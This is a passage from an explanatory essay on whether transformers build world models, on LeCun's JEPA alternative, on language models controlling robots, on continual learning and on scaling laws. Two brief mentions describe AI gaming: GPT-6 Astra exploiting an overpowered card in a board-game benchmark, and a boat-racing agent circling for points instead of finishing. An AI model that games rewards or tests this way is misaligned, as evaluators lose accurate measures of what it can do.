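Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, which they represented as a graph of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way links. The directions connected pairs of points taken from taxi records. One network was trained only on shortest routes, a second on routes that were shortest under varying traffic, and a third on random walks. On new pairs of points, between 96% and 99% of the networks' directions were valid, and the first network found the true shortest route 97% of the time.

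Further tests made the networks look much worse. If two routes reach the same corner and have the same destination, a network should allow the same continuations for both. On this test, where 1 is perfect, the networks trained on shortest and traffic-adjusted routes scored 0.10 and 0.05, and the one trained on wandering scored 0.50. The researchers also drew the map implied by the third network's directions, and it contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. Finally, they forced detours by replacing some of a network's turns with random legal ones. The table gives the share of journeys that stayed valid.

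| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest in varying traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random wandering | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) examined the internal vectors of this study's third network and found a good map, although the usual conclusion from the study is that a network can give near-perfect directions with an incoherent map. The researchers could read the taxi's current position from the vectors with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of intersections. They also "teleported" the taxi to a corner one move from its destination, by subtracting the vector for its present corner and adding the vector for the new one. In 93% of 200 trials the network then chose the right turn from the new corner, which it never did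 without the edit. The network also had a separate internal compass that pointed towards the destination. When the researchers removed it, the turns stayed legal but the taxi rarely reached distant places.

The implied map looked so wrong because the network represents thousands of corners in a few hundred dimensions, which makes their vectors overlap. On long journeys of a kind that training almost never included, the signal for the true position weakens, and the signal for a different corner can replace it. The network then makes a turn that would be legal at that other corner. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal during the journey, the share of rides with no illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Success under detours rose from 63.1% to only 71.9%.

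The first two networks do have poor maps. In the one trained on shortest routes, the researchers could reliably read the position at only 12.7% of intersections. Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast in Othello, where a network trained on random games handled forced moves almost perfectly and one trained on championship games failed immediately. Skilled play and sensible driving cover only a small part of what the rules allow. All these networks are transformers, so the contrast is evidence about training data and gives little reason to think the architecture is at fault.

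### What researchers find in larger models

Similar structures appear in models trained on ordinary text. Lindsey's group at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features representing Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced them with the features for California, it answered "Sacramento". Wes Gurnee and colleagues, also at Anthropic, found that the same model keeps a running count of the characters in a line and compares it with the line's width to determine where to break, although it receives only tokens and no image of the page.

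Matthieu Tehenan and colleagues (2025) gave language models descriptions of objects in a scene and could read the objects' positions from the models' internal vectors. Editing those vectors showed that the models were using them. Belinda Li and colleagues (2025) trained language models on swaps like those in the cups problem and found that the models learned to combine the swaps in groups, much as the people in that example do.

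Other experiments have found clear failures. In 2025 Vafa's group trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it learned to predict them accurately. When they trained it further to predict the force on each planet, the forces followed no sensible law, and the best-fitting formula changed from one sample of solar systems to the next. The network had learned to continue orbits without learning the law of gravity. Michael Lepori and colleagues (2026) found that models can build a representation from their prompt and then fail to use it. Beckmann and colleagues suggest studying how well a network builds such representations, locates itself in them and uses them, since simply asking whether it has a world model hides these differences. That seems right, though it makes it harder to draw a conclusion about language models in general from the evidence.

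### LeCun's case for learning from the senses

Yann LeCun uses "world model" to mean something more specific than an internal map. In an April lecture, he defined it as a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action, and predicts the next state (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). He said current systems are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world" because they cannot make such predictions.

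The technical argument in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) begins with the difference between words and video. A language model can give a probability to every possible next token because the number of tokens is limited. Nobody can list the possible next frames of a video, since even a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 brightness values, and at 256 levels each there are about 10^473,000 such images. Most of the detail, such as the exact movement of leaves, is also impossible to predict from earlier frames.

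The number of possible frames is a weaker objection than it seems. A page of 500 tokens has 10^2,500 possible versions, but language models can still write one because they predict one token at a time. Video generators also build frames in steps, without listing all the alternatives. LeCun's falling-pen example supports a stronger objection, that predicting such detail wastes effort. He compares leaving it out to using the gas law PV = nRT, which predicts pressure from temperature while ignoring the position of every molecule.

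His argument that text contains too little data rests on the comparison with a four-year-old. One version of the calculation goes as follows:

text: 2 × 10^13 tokens × 3 bytes = 6 × 10^13 bytes, or 60 terabytes (TB)

vision: 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million bytes per second ≈ 1.15 × 10^14 bytes, or roughly 100 TB

The first line is the training text of a large model, and the second is what reaches a four-year-old's brain through the two optic nerves. Each nerve has about a million fibres, and each fibre carries one byte per second. LeCun repeated the comparison in Paris in July 2026, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026).

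The result depends heavily on the assumed rate, and reasonable ways of counting give very different rates. In 2024 LeCun used ten bytes per fibre, which makes the second figure ten times larger. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that year that human thought and action run at about 10 bits per second, which comes to 72 megabytes over 16,000 hours. Their estimate measures what people do with their senses rather than what they could learn from them.

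Visual data is also much more redundant than text. Both eyes see nearly the same scene, and a wall looks much the same from one second to the next. LeCun replies that redundancy is useful, because a system can only learn to predict data whose parts depend on each other. This is fair, but raw bytes are still a poor measure of how much there is to learn, and his own design deliberately discards most of them. Children who are blind from birth also learn language and reason normally without any of the 100 TB, which is another difficulty for the estimate, although they can learn from touch, hearing and their own movement.

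Even if the figures are right, they do not show that a new architecture is necessary, because transformers can also train on images and video. People upload 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, so the site receives the four-year-old's 16,000 hours in about half an hour. The argument then rests on how to learn from video and on a child's ability to push things and see what happens.

### Predicting a summary instead of the pixels

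LeCun's proposed replacement, JEPA, has an encoder that turns what the system sees now into a vector, a second encoder that does the same for what comes next, and a predictor that tries to get from the first vector to the second. The two encoders may share their weights. For a system that acts, the predictor also receives the action. With the notation of *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) slightly simplified, the training software minimises the average of

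‖P(E(o_t), a_t) − E(o_{t+1})‖² + λR(E)

E is the encoder, o_t the observation at time t, a_t the action and P the predictor. The first term is the squared distance between the predicted vector and the actual one. This term does not compare pixels, so the encoder can leave out the leaves and keep the position of the cup.

The encoder can also leave out everything. If E gives the vector (0, 0) for every image, P can make the first term zero by always outputting (0, 0). Researchers call this collapse. One way to prevent it is the second term, R, which penalises the encoder unless its vectors for different images spread out evenly in all directions. λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the video model V-JEPA 2, the weights of the second encoder are instead a slowly updated average of the first encoder's, and training does not adjust them directly.

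Neither method guarantees that the encoder keeps the right information. In 2022 Vlad Sobal, LeCun and colleagues found that such systems can focus on a fixed background pattern, because a pattern that never changes is easy to predict.

A trained system can plan by search. It encodes a picture of the goal, generates many possible sequences of actions, and runs the predictor repeatedly to estimate where each would lead. It then carries out the first action of the sequence whose predicted final vector is closest to the goal's, takes a new observation and replans. LeCun says pure language models do no such search. He grants that systems that generate many answers and select the best do a primitive form of it, but he wants the search to run over abstract states instead of strings of tokens.

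### What the alternative has achieved

Meta's *V-JEPA 2* (2025) trained a model on more than a million hours of internet video, about sixty times what a four-year-old has seen. It then added a component, trained on 62 hours of robot recordings, that predicts the effects of a robot's actions. The combined system controlled robot arms in two laboratories that were not in its data. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. Octo, an earlier model that imitates demonstrations, succeeded in 15% and 10%.

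These were simple tasks, and people supplied pictures of the intermediate goals, such as the arm holding the cup, so the system had to find the movements but not the plan. According to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), it took about 16 seconds to choose each action, while a comparable system that generates pixels took about four minutes. This difference is good evidence for LeCun's view that planning does not need realistic images.

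*LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) reports an improved version of the method that learns to choose actions and predict their results together. Compared with earlier systems of this type, it raised the success rate from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks that involve a lot of contact between objects, and from 10.9% to 46.2% on longer tasks. It also planned 32 times faster. Long sequences of actions still seem difficult, since it failed at more than half of the longer tasks.

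LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has shown much less. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that it had about a dozen staff and no product in June 2026. In September its co-founder Michael Rabbat said it was still doing research and had no plans to announce products, according to Cadena 3's *Las empresas de modelos mundiales mantienen secretos sobre sus innovaciones tecnológicas*. This is hardly a failure for a company founded that year, and LeCun said at Brown that within five years researchers might at best be convinced they were on a good path. But the case for the architecture still depends on research from Meta and university groups, and none of that research has produced a system with general abilities close to those of a large language model.

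### Robots controlled by language models

If language models had no usable model of physical things, they should be hopeless at controlling robots, and until recently they mostly were. In the autumn of 2025, the testing company Andon Labs had several of them control a robot vacuum cleaner in an office and do tasks such as fetching butter. Jacobs reports in *LLMs tried to run a robot in the real world* that the best model scored 40%, compared with 95% for people.

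*OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, from Understanding Robots, describes two ways engineers had found round the problem. In 2022 Google used a language model to break a job into steps such as "obtain a rag", and left the movements to other software. A year later it trained a language model with vision on 130,000 robot demonstrations, so that the model output the gripper's position directly. Systems of this second kind, called vision-language-action models, are usually small enough to react quickly. General models lagged far behind them. In July 2026 Anthropic found that the best general model succeeded at 5.5% of the tasks in a standard robot-arm test, compared with 86% for a specialised one.

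The release of GPT-6 Astra in September changed the evidence. The table gives success rates from *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) on RoboDojo, a simulated test. DM0.5 and GalaxeaVLA are specialised robot models.

| Model | All tasks | Precision | Long tasks | Open tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 22.5% | 4.0% | 8.3% | 31.0% |
| DM0.5 | 19.3% | 16.8% | 19.5% | 2.1% |
| GalaxeaVLA | 14.9% | 20.4% | 32.3% | 1.6% |
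| GPT-5.5 | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.8% |

Astra's first place depends on the mix of tasks. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* notes that Astra did well where a task needed general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest number, and badly at inserting tubes into a rack. Another model would have come first if the test had included a few more tasks like the tube insertion. The rise from under 1% to 22.5% between two general models is less easily explained by the mix of tasks.

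Nvidia's researchers got a similar result on a different simulated test. Astra succeeded 74.8% of the time without being trained on robot data for the task, while the best specialised model on the leaderboard succeeded 51.0% of the time, according to unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026). Each success cost about $36. A cheaper method reached 66.3% at about $2 per success, but took 18.6 seconds per decision, whereas specialised models take milliseconds. V-JEPA 2 takes a similar 16 seconds, so slow planning is not unique to language models, though the two systems ran on different tasks and hardware.

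The delay can be serious when a robot has to walk. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), by a team at the robotics company Galbot, reports that 30 seconds of movement took 250 calls to Astra. The calls took about 40 seconds each, or nearly three hours in total, and the simulated robot had to wait for them in mid-step. Better software can shorten the delay. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a trial in which real robot arms had to stand three bottles upright. Letting Astra send several commands at once cut the median time from 16.6 minutes to 4 and raised its successes from five in ten attempts to ten in ten.

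The other weakness is using hands. In November the testing company Artificial Analysis had nine leading models write code to control a simulated humanoid. All of them steered it through a warehouse without touching the packages, and GPT-6.2 Astra, the best overall, could play a toy piano. None got any laundry into a washing machine, and together they placed five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. Whenever a model got a box onto a shelf, it had the robot press the box between its palms instead of gripping it.

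This is roughly the pattern to expect if text and images teach a model a lot about where things are and what they are for, but little about how they feel to hold. LeCun's phrase "completely helpless" proved too strong within six months of the lecture. His narrower claim, that such data leave out much of what is needed to control a body, still fits the results. But more robot data might supply what is missing without a new architecture, and Astra's success at so many tasks it wasn't trained on makes that more plausible. No published test has yet compared Astra with a system of LeCun's type on the same tasks.

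In November, OpenAI dissolved its separate robotics team and moved the researchers into its main research group, according to Infobae's *OpenAI disolvió su equipo de robótica* (2026). At the start of the year, those researchers had expected to build on Sora, the company's video generator, but they changed their minds when general models turned out to work directly. OpenAI was also cutting costs at the time of the decision. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, still sees a need for small models that run on the robot itself and do not depend on a connection.

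Some companies already mix the approaches. Amazon's FAR-1 has 62 billion weights, takes in and produces both text and images, and answers a question about a new image in under 200 milliseconds, according to Infobae's *Amazon presentó FAR-1, una IA para robots que ya funciona* (2026). It can also act as a simulator by generating future frames of a scene, which is the pixel-level prediction that LeCun advises against. Amazon runs it on about 500 warehouse robots but has not said what they do.

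## Learning after training ends

More robot data can improve a model only if someone trains it again. Developers normally leave a language model's weights unchanged after releasing it, so the network doesn't change as people use it. Critics see this as one of the clearest differences between language models and people. The models can still learn from the text they are given, but what they learn this way doesn't last.

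### A correction on Monday

Suppose a company's assistant drafts invoices with payment due in 30 days. On Monday a manager tells it that hospitals get 60 days. On Friday a colleague asks it for an invoice to a hospital.

For the rest of Monday's conversation the assistant will probably get this right, because the correction is in its context window and attention can look it up each time. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it changes no weights. In 2023 Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed that a simplified attention layer can use examples in a prompt to get the same effect as a training step that changes weights, which helps explain how a frozen network can follow a new rule. But the learning lasts only while the text stays in the context window. If Friday's request comes in a new conversation, the assistant will write 30 days. If Monday's conversation has run all week, the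 harness may have replaced its early part with a summary, and the assistant can still use the rule only if the summary mentions it.

The harness can also save a note, "Hospital invoices: 60 days", and add it to Friday's prompt. This works if the model records the rule, the harness finds the note and the model applies it. If the company moves hospitals to 45 days on Wednesday and nobody deletes the old note, Friday's prompt may contain both rules. Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026) describes a start-up that is developing a more elaborate version, in which a second model learns a company's practices and rewrites prompts before they reach the main model.

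With fine-tuning, the company trains the model on Monday night, and on Friday the model can apply the rule without a note. But the manager's single sentence is poor training material. Lukas Berglund and colleagues found in 2023 that models fine-tuned on statements of the form "A is B" usually could not answer questions that started from B. The rule therefore has to appear in many forms, which a model can write itself. In 2025, Adam Zweiger and colleagues trained a model to generate its own study material from a passage. It then answered 47% of questions about the passage correctly without seeing it, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. Fine-tuning also makes the model harder for the provider to serve, because many customers share the same weights and this company now needs its own copy, or a small set of extra weights stored separately.

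A fourth kind of system changes some of its weights while it reads the manager's message. The best-known research designs reset those weights for each new text, so on Friday the assistant would again write 30 days unless the software had saved the changed weights.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of AI agents, gives a formula that covers all these cases. In slightly simplified notation it is

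(W′, s′) = U(W, s, e)

W stands for the model's weights, s for whatever the harness saves, e for new experience, and U for the procedure that updates W and s. Saving notes changes s, and fine-tuning changes W. On this definition, an agent with frozen weights can still learn continually by updating s.

### Why new training erases old skills

Fine-tuning is risky because a network uses the same weights for many different skills. A toy network with two weights, a and b, is enough to show the problem. It predicts the number of days until payment as

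days = a + b·h

where h is 1 for a hospital and 0 for any other customer. Before the correction, a is 30 and b is 0, so everyone gets 30 days. Now train the network on hospital invoices alone. Both weights contribute equally to the prediction for a hospital, so each training step changes them by the same amount, and they end up at a = 45 and b = 15. Hospitals now get 60 days, which is right, but everyone else gets 45. The network had room for both rules, since a = 30 and b = 30 would satisfy them. It lost the old one because the new data contained no examples of it.

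In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen reported that a small network taught to add 1 to other numbers lost that ability when it was then taught to add 2. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it also affects language models. In 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues trained a language model on a set of new facts, and its score on older general-knowledge questions fell by 89%. When they trained only a small set of added weights, the score still fell by 71%.

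The oldest remedy is to mix examples of the old skills into the new training. In the toy network, adding invoices for other customers leads to the right weights. But a company that fine-tunes someone else's model rarely has the original training data. In 2017, James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind proposed estimating which weights matter most for earlier skills and making those weights harder to change. In the toy network, if a stays at 30, b has to make the whole adjustment and rises to 30. The method works less cleanly in a large network, because many weights matter for several skills.

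With two newer methods, models forget much less. Lin's group gave the model a large table of memory slots and updated only the slots it used much more for the new facts than for ordinary text. The model learned as many new facts as before, and its score on the old questions fell by 11%. Idan Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) use the model as its own teacher. With the note about hospitals in its prompt, the model can already write correct invoices, so they train the same model to produce similar answers without the note. This moves the model towards answers it could already give, which disturbs its other abilities less. In their experiments, one model learned several skills in succession without getting worse at the earlier ones. An assistant that learned on the job for years would need to keep its earlier abilities through thousands of such updates.

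### Networks that change as they read

In test-time training, the network keeps learning from the text it receives during use. In 2024, Yu Sun and colleagues proposed a version that builds on recurrent layers. The running state in their design is itself a small network, and each new token trains it slightly.

Titans, which Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google introduced at the turn of 2025, adds rules for what to store and what to forget. Its memory M is a small network that learns to return the value v_t when it receives the key k_t, where keys and values are the same kind of vectors that attention uses. At each token the software computes

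S_t = η S_(t−1) − δ ∇‖M_(t−1)(k_t) − v_t‖²

M_t = (1 − α) M_(t−1) + S_t

∇ is the gradient, which shows how to change the memory's weights to reduce its error. If the memory already returns the right value, the gradient is zero and the token adds nothing new. A surprising token produces a large change, so "hospitals have 60 days" would change the memory more than a greeting would. η sets how much of that change carries over to the following tokens, since the details often come after the surprise. δ sets the size of each step, and α sets how quickly old contents fade.

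The largest Titans model in the study had 760 million weights. Titans outperformed GPT-4 on a test that hides facts in very long texts, and the design could handle texts of more than two million tokens. Google had not released the code, so Gavriel Di Nepi and colleagues rebuilt a light version later in 2025 and tried it on other tasks, including forecasting. Their version did not always beat established methods, but adding the memory module consistently improved results over attention alone.

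Behrouz and colleagues extended the idea in November 2025 under the name nested learning. When an ordinary transformer is in use, its context changes with every token and its weights never change. Nested learning adds blocks of weights that update at intermediate rates. A rule from Monday could enter a fast-updating block and gradually reach a slower one, where later conversations would be less likely to overwrite it. Their prototype, Hope, had 1.3 billion weights and averaged about 57% on a set of standard language and reasoning tests, compared with 52% for a similar transformer. That makes it a good small language model, but these tests give little evidence of whether it could remember a billing rule for months.

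Arnuv Tandon and colleagues (2025) took a transformer whose attention covers only recent tokens and kept training it to predict the next token as it read. With 3 billion weights, it kept pace with full attention at predicting text as the context grew to 128,000 tokens, and it ran 2.7 times faster at that length. It was much worse at finding one exact detail in a long text, which is a serious weakness when a task depends on that detail. Still, the experiment shows that a network can learn during use and remain close to a standard transformer.

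Like language models, world models of the kind LeCun favours normally stop learning when training ends. NYU Center for Data Science's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) describes a method, co-authored by LeCun, for correcting such a model while it plans, for example when an object turns out to be lighter than expected.

### What agents retain from practice

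*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song, Marcus and others, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divides it into ten abilities worth ten points each. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57, but both got zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information. Both also got four out of ten for retrieving stored knowledge without making things up.

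One item under memory storage, which closely matches the billing example, tests whether a system can link a rule or correction to a particular setting and keep applying it without prompting. An assistant would seem to pass if its harness supplied the right note every time, even though its weights had not changed. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) regard using a long context in place of memory as a contortion that becomes impractical over weeks or months. Khoja also co-authored the definition. Hendrycks and colleagues list no scores on their website for models newer than GPT-5, but other groups have since measured how much agents improve with practice.

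Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, give agents a series of related problems. In one series, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure table names, and scores more if it needs fewer exploratory queries. Halfway through, the tables get new names, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong. Each system does the problems with and without access to its earlier experience, and its gain is

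(score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

The table shows the average gain across six subjects for two ways of remembering. A system that learned nothing would gain 0%, and one that reached the maximum would gain 100%.

| Model | Full history in context | Model's own notes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 9.4% |

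The 25.4% was the best result for any system. Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context beats dedicated memory tools, but their evidence is mixed. Gemini did slightly better with notes than with plain context, and GPT-5.4 gained equally from plain context and Mem0, a tool that extracts and retrieves memories automatically. The series were also only tens of problems long, which favours keeping everything in context. More usefully, the researchers found that agents often stuck to early mistaken beliefs after feedback had shown them to be wrong. They did not test any system that updates its weights.

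Results from a board game show how quickly such measurements can go out of date. Earthborne Rangers is an obscure card-based game about exploring a wilderness, with up to 21 objectives to reach in the part used for the test. In July, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported that leading models showed no improvement over 30 playthroughs, even though they could take notes. They kept making the same tactical mistakes and tried few of the available decks. Epoch took this as evidence that models remain fairly limited by their training data.

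By October, newer models were learning. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* compares a model's best score in the last two of ten playthroughs with its best score when it gets only two. In one setting, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from the extra practice, and other leading models gained two or three. GPT-6 Astra's scores had jumped in September partly because it learned to exploit one very powerful card, which Epoch then banned. The strongest human player had also exploited that card. Much of the improvement in learning seems to come from better notes, since models can carry lessons between playthroughs only through notes and summaries. An outside audit in July had found that agents left contradictions in their notes, and such contradictions would leave an assistant with two billing rules.

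Agents have more trouble with sequences of office work. *Continual Learning Exam* has 120 tasks from 89 professional roles, and each task has five assignments that build on one another. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code harness, completed 47.7% of the assignments and finished all five in 23.3% of the tasks. An agent that fails one assignment cannot attempt the next, so these figures depend on both the ability to learn and the ability to do the work. Progress may be fast here too, since ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* finds that the speed at which agents learn from their surroundings has doubled about every three months.

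The laboratories accept that the problem is unsolved. In an interview after the release of GPT-5.5 in 2026, Yann Dubois, who helps lead OpenAI's later stages of training, said a model is arguably more useful on its first day at a company than most new employees, but hardly improves after that, while the employees get better. The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois* records his surprise that a solution has taken so long. He did not know why, though he mentioned that it is hard to decide which information a model may share within a company. He thought enough resources would solve the problem.

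Khoja and Hiscott expect that continual learning needs a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models, but probably not a new paradigm. They quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who suggested in August 2025 that a model could update its weights while it works through its context. Mark Girolami, a co-founder of Devotion, told Tech.eu that the problem comes mainly from how companies design and deploy their systems, not necessarily from the architecture. His company sells a remedy of that kind, but the experiments with test-time training give his view some support.

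### Twenty hours behind the wheel

A learner also has to get by on a reasonable amount of experience. LeCun made this point in answer to Elon Musk, who had greeted the Riemann proof in November 2026 as the arrival of superintelligence. LeCun said that 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours. According to NDTV, he added that companies have billions of hours of driving data but still have no level 5 car, one that can drive itself anywhere and in any conditions.

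People learn to drive with far less practice than self-driving cars have had. Transformer reports that Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. A person learning to drive covers 600 miles in 20 hours at 30 miles an hour, so Waymo's cars have driven more than 300,000 times as far on real roads. But most of those miles came after the cars could already drive, so we can't tell from the total how few they needed to learn.

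The teenager's 17 years of earlier training include about 100,000 waking hours, at 16 hours a day, of watching things move and guessing what other people will do. The 20 hours of driving practice are therefore closer to fine-tuning than to training from scratch. A fairer comparison would give a general model with broad pretraining 20 hours of driving and then test it. Earlier training doesn't fully explain why the teenager learns to drive so quickly, because a language model has had an enormous amount of it too.

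Another reader told LeCun that superhuman self-driving cars were already carrying customers. Some evidence for this comes from Waymo's own researchers, who reported in 2025 that across 56.7 million miles its cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same areas. The cars fall short of level 5 because they work only in areas the company has prepared, but few people would trust a driver with 20 hours' practice in all conditions either. The reader's reply is about how well the cars drive, while LeCun's complaint is also about how much practice they needed, so both can be right under Chollet's distinction between skill and intelligence.

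Language models have recently become much more efficient at learning. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expected that models would still need more actions than people to learn an unfamiliar game, even when they eventually solved it. Astra's results proved this wrong, and ARC Prize now says that once a leading model has understood a game's mechanics, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. The games are far simpler than driving in traffic, but the result shows that a transformer with enough pretraining can learn some new things from very little experience. What it learns stays in its context, so Astra would have to learn a game again the following week unless something saved its notes.

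### Learning without human examples

Richard Sutton and David Silver want agents to learn mostly from their own actions. In a 2025 paper on what they call the era of experience, they predict that data from this experience will eventually far exceed the human data used to train current systems, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round*. Their agents would keep adapting for months or years, with no separate training stage. A health agent, for example, could track someone's sleep and activity over that time and learn which advice works.

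Their main argument is that imitation ties a system to what people already believe. A model trained on writings from 5,000 years ago might explain a physical event by spirits, and one trained on writings from 300 years ago would use Newton's mechanics. To find out that a theory is wrong, an agent has to make predictions, act and observe the result. In a Wired interview relayed by Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver*, Silver also compares human data to a fossil fuel. Human data gave the field a remarkable short cut, but he regards systems that learn for themselves as the renewable source.

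Silver's best evidence is AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that in 2017 learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, without any human games. It beat the strongest specialised programs, but it played 44 million games of chess in training, so it is a poor answer to the example of the teenager who needs only 20 hours of practice. Learning from experience removes the need for human data, but it doesn't by itself make learning efficient.

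Games also have exact rules and a clear winner, and a computer can easily play millions of them. Outside games, someone has to decide what counts as success. Transformer describes an early OpenAI experiment with a boat-racing game, in which the agent circled endlessly to collect points instead of finishing the race. Sutton and Silver suggest that people's feedback could keep adjusting the reward, so human judgement would again guide what is worth achieving. Language models already learn partly from their own attempts when a checker can grade them, so the dispute is largely about whether to start from human text.

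Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, intends to start without it. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that investors valued the company at $5 billion in April. Three of its new co-founders worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which reached the top level of the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019. AlphaStar is an imperfect precedent for this approach, because it began by imitating human games and its network included a transformer. In June the company agreed to rent advanced Nvidia chips from Google's cloud service, according to Adshead (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*.

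Ineffable has so far announced only funding, staff and hardware. It has no product, and Transformer expects it won't have one for quite some time. The most relevant published result comes from the founders' time at DeepMind. In 2025 Silver, Junhyuk Oh (who now runs reinforcement learning at Ineffable) and others published a system that discovered its own rule for learning from rewards. The rule outperformed human-designed rules on a standard set of Atari video games, and it also worked on games that weren't used to discover it.

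## Whether larger training runs still bring gains

Ineffable Intelligence plans to do without human text, but the leading laboratories still start from it and keep investing in pretraining. By 2025 many researchers thought that pretraining would bring few further gains. They based this on a formula that predicts diminishing returns and on a very large model that had disappointed its users. In November 2026 OpenAI published measurements that let outsiders check this view, at least for one company.

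### A formula for diminishing returns

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. One formula described how well the models predicted text they had not seen:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, another name for the log-perplexity. N is the number of weights in the network, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. A/N^a is the extra loss from too small a network, and B/D^b is the extra loss from too little text. E is the loss that remains however large N and D become, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, nobody can be sure whether the next word after "She opened the" is "door" or "window".

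Hoffmann's group estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, a at 0.34, B at 410.7 and b at 0.28. Because the exponents a and b are small, using ten times as many weights divides the second term by only about 2.2, and using ten times as much text divides the third by only about 1.9. The table applies the formula to networks trained on 20 tokens per weight, roughly the best balance the group found. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations.

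| Weights | Tokens | Operations | Predicted loss | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 | 2.58 | – |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 | 2.13 | 0.45 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.91 | 0.22 |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.80 | 0.11 |

Each row takes a hundred times as much computation as the one above it but brings half as much improvement. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues found errors in the original estimates and got somewhat different constants, but returns still diminish with those constants.

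The formula contains no point at which scaling stops working. It holds only for one way of training, and a better training method or cleaner data can lower the loss at the same N and D. The formula does not predict how often researchers will find such improvements, or what a model can do at a given loss.

### Why scaling seemed to be over

In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. A month later Ilya Sutskever told a conference that pretraining as researchers knew it would end, because there is only one internet to train on. If the amount of training data, D, stops growing, the part of the loss that depends on it, B/D^b, stops shrinking.

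OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. It cost developers thirty times as much per input token as GPT-4o, and it was worse at mathematics than o1, a reasoning model OpenAI was already selling. The company withdrew GPT-4.5 from its developer service within five months.

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics, in which 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield artificial general intelligence. This figure, which critics of language models often cite, covers several different opinions. Someone who expected one more training method to be enough could have given the same answer as someone who wanted to replace the transformer. It is also unclear whether "current AI approaches" included the reasoning models that had just appeared. Most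 respondents worked outside the companies that train the largest models, so they could not have seen those companies' measurements of pretraining.

### OpenAI's record

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the log-perplexity of 13 base models, which have only been through pretraining. The measurements used a fixed sample of OpenAI's code that the company had kept out of the models' training data. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began to solve open problems in mathematics about 0.76.

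Raising e to the power of the log-perplexity gives the perplexity itself:

e^0.91 ≈ 2.48  e^0.76 ≈ 2.14

A perplexity of 2.14 means that the model is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.14 equally likely tokens. The drop from 2.48 means that the newer model typically gives the correct next token a 16% higher probability. These gains multiply over a passage of 100 tokens, so the newer model gives the whole passage a probability about three million times higher.

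Pachocki argues that most of what models can do follows from their loss. GPT-4 was the first to make productive use of a chain of thought, and models with a loss below 0.8 became very good at mathematics and at finding security flaws. He expects further abilities to appear at around 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know which, and he grants that nobody could have predicted the earlier ones from the loss either. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that the record shows that lower loss caused the new abilities, since nearly everything about the models was improving over the same period.

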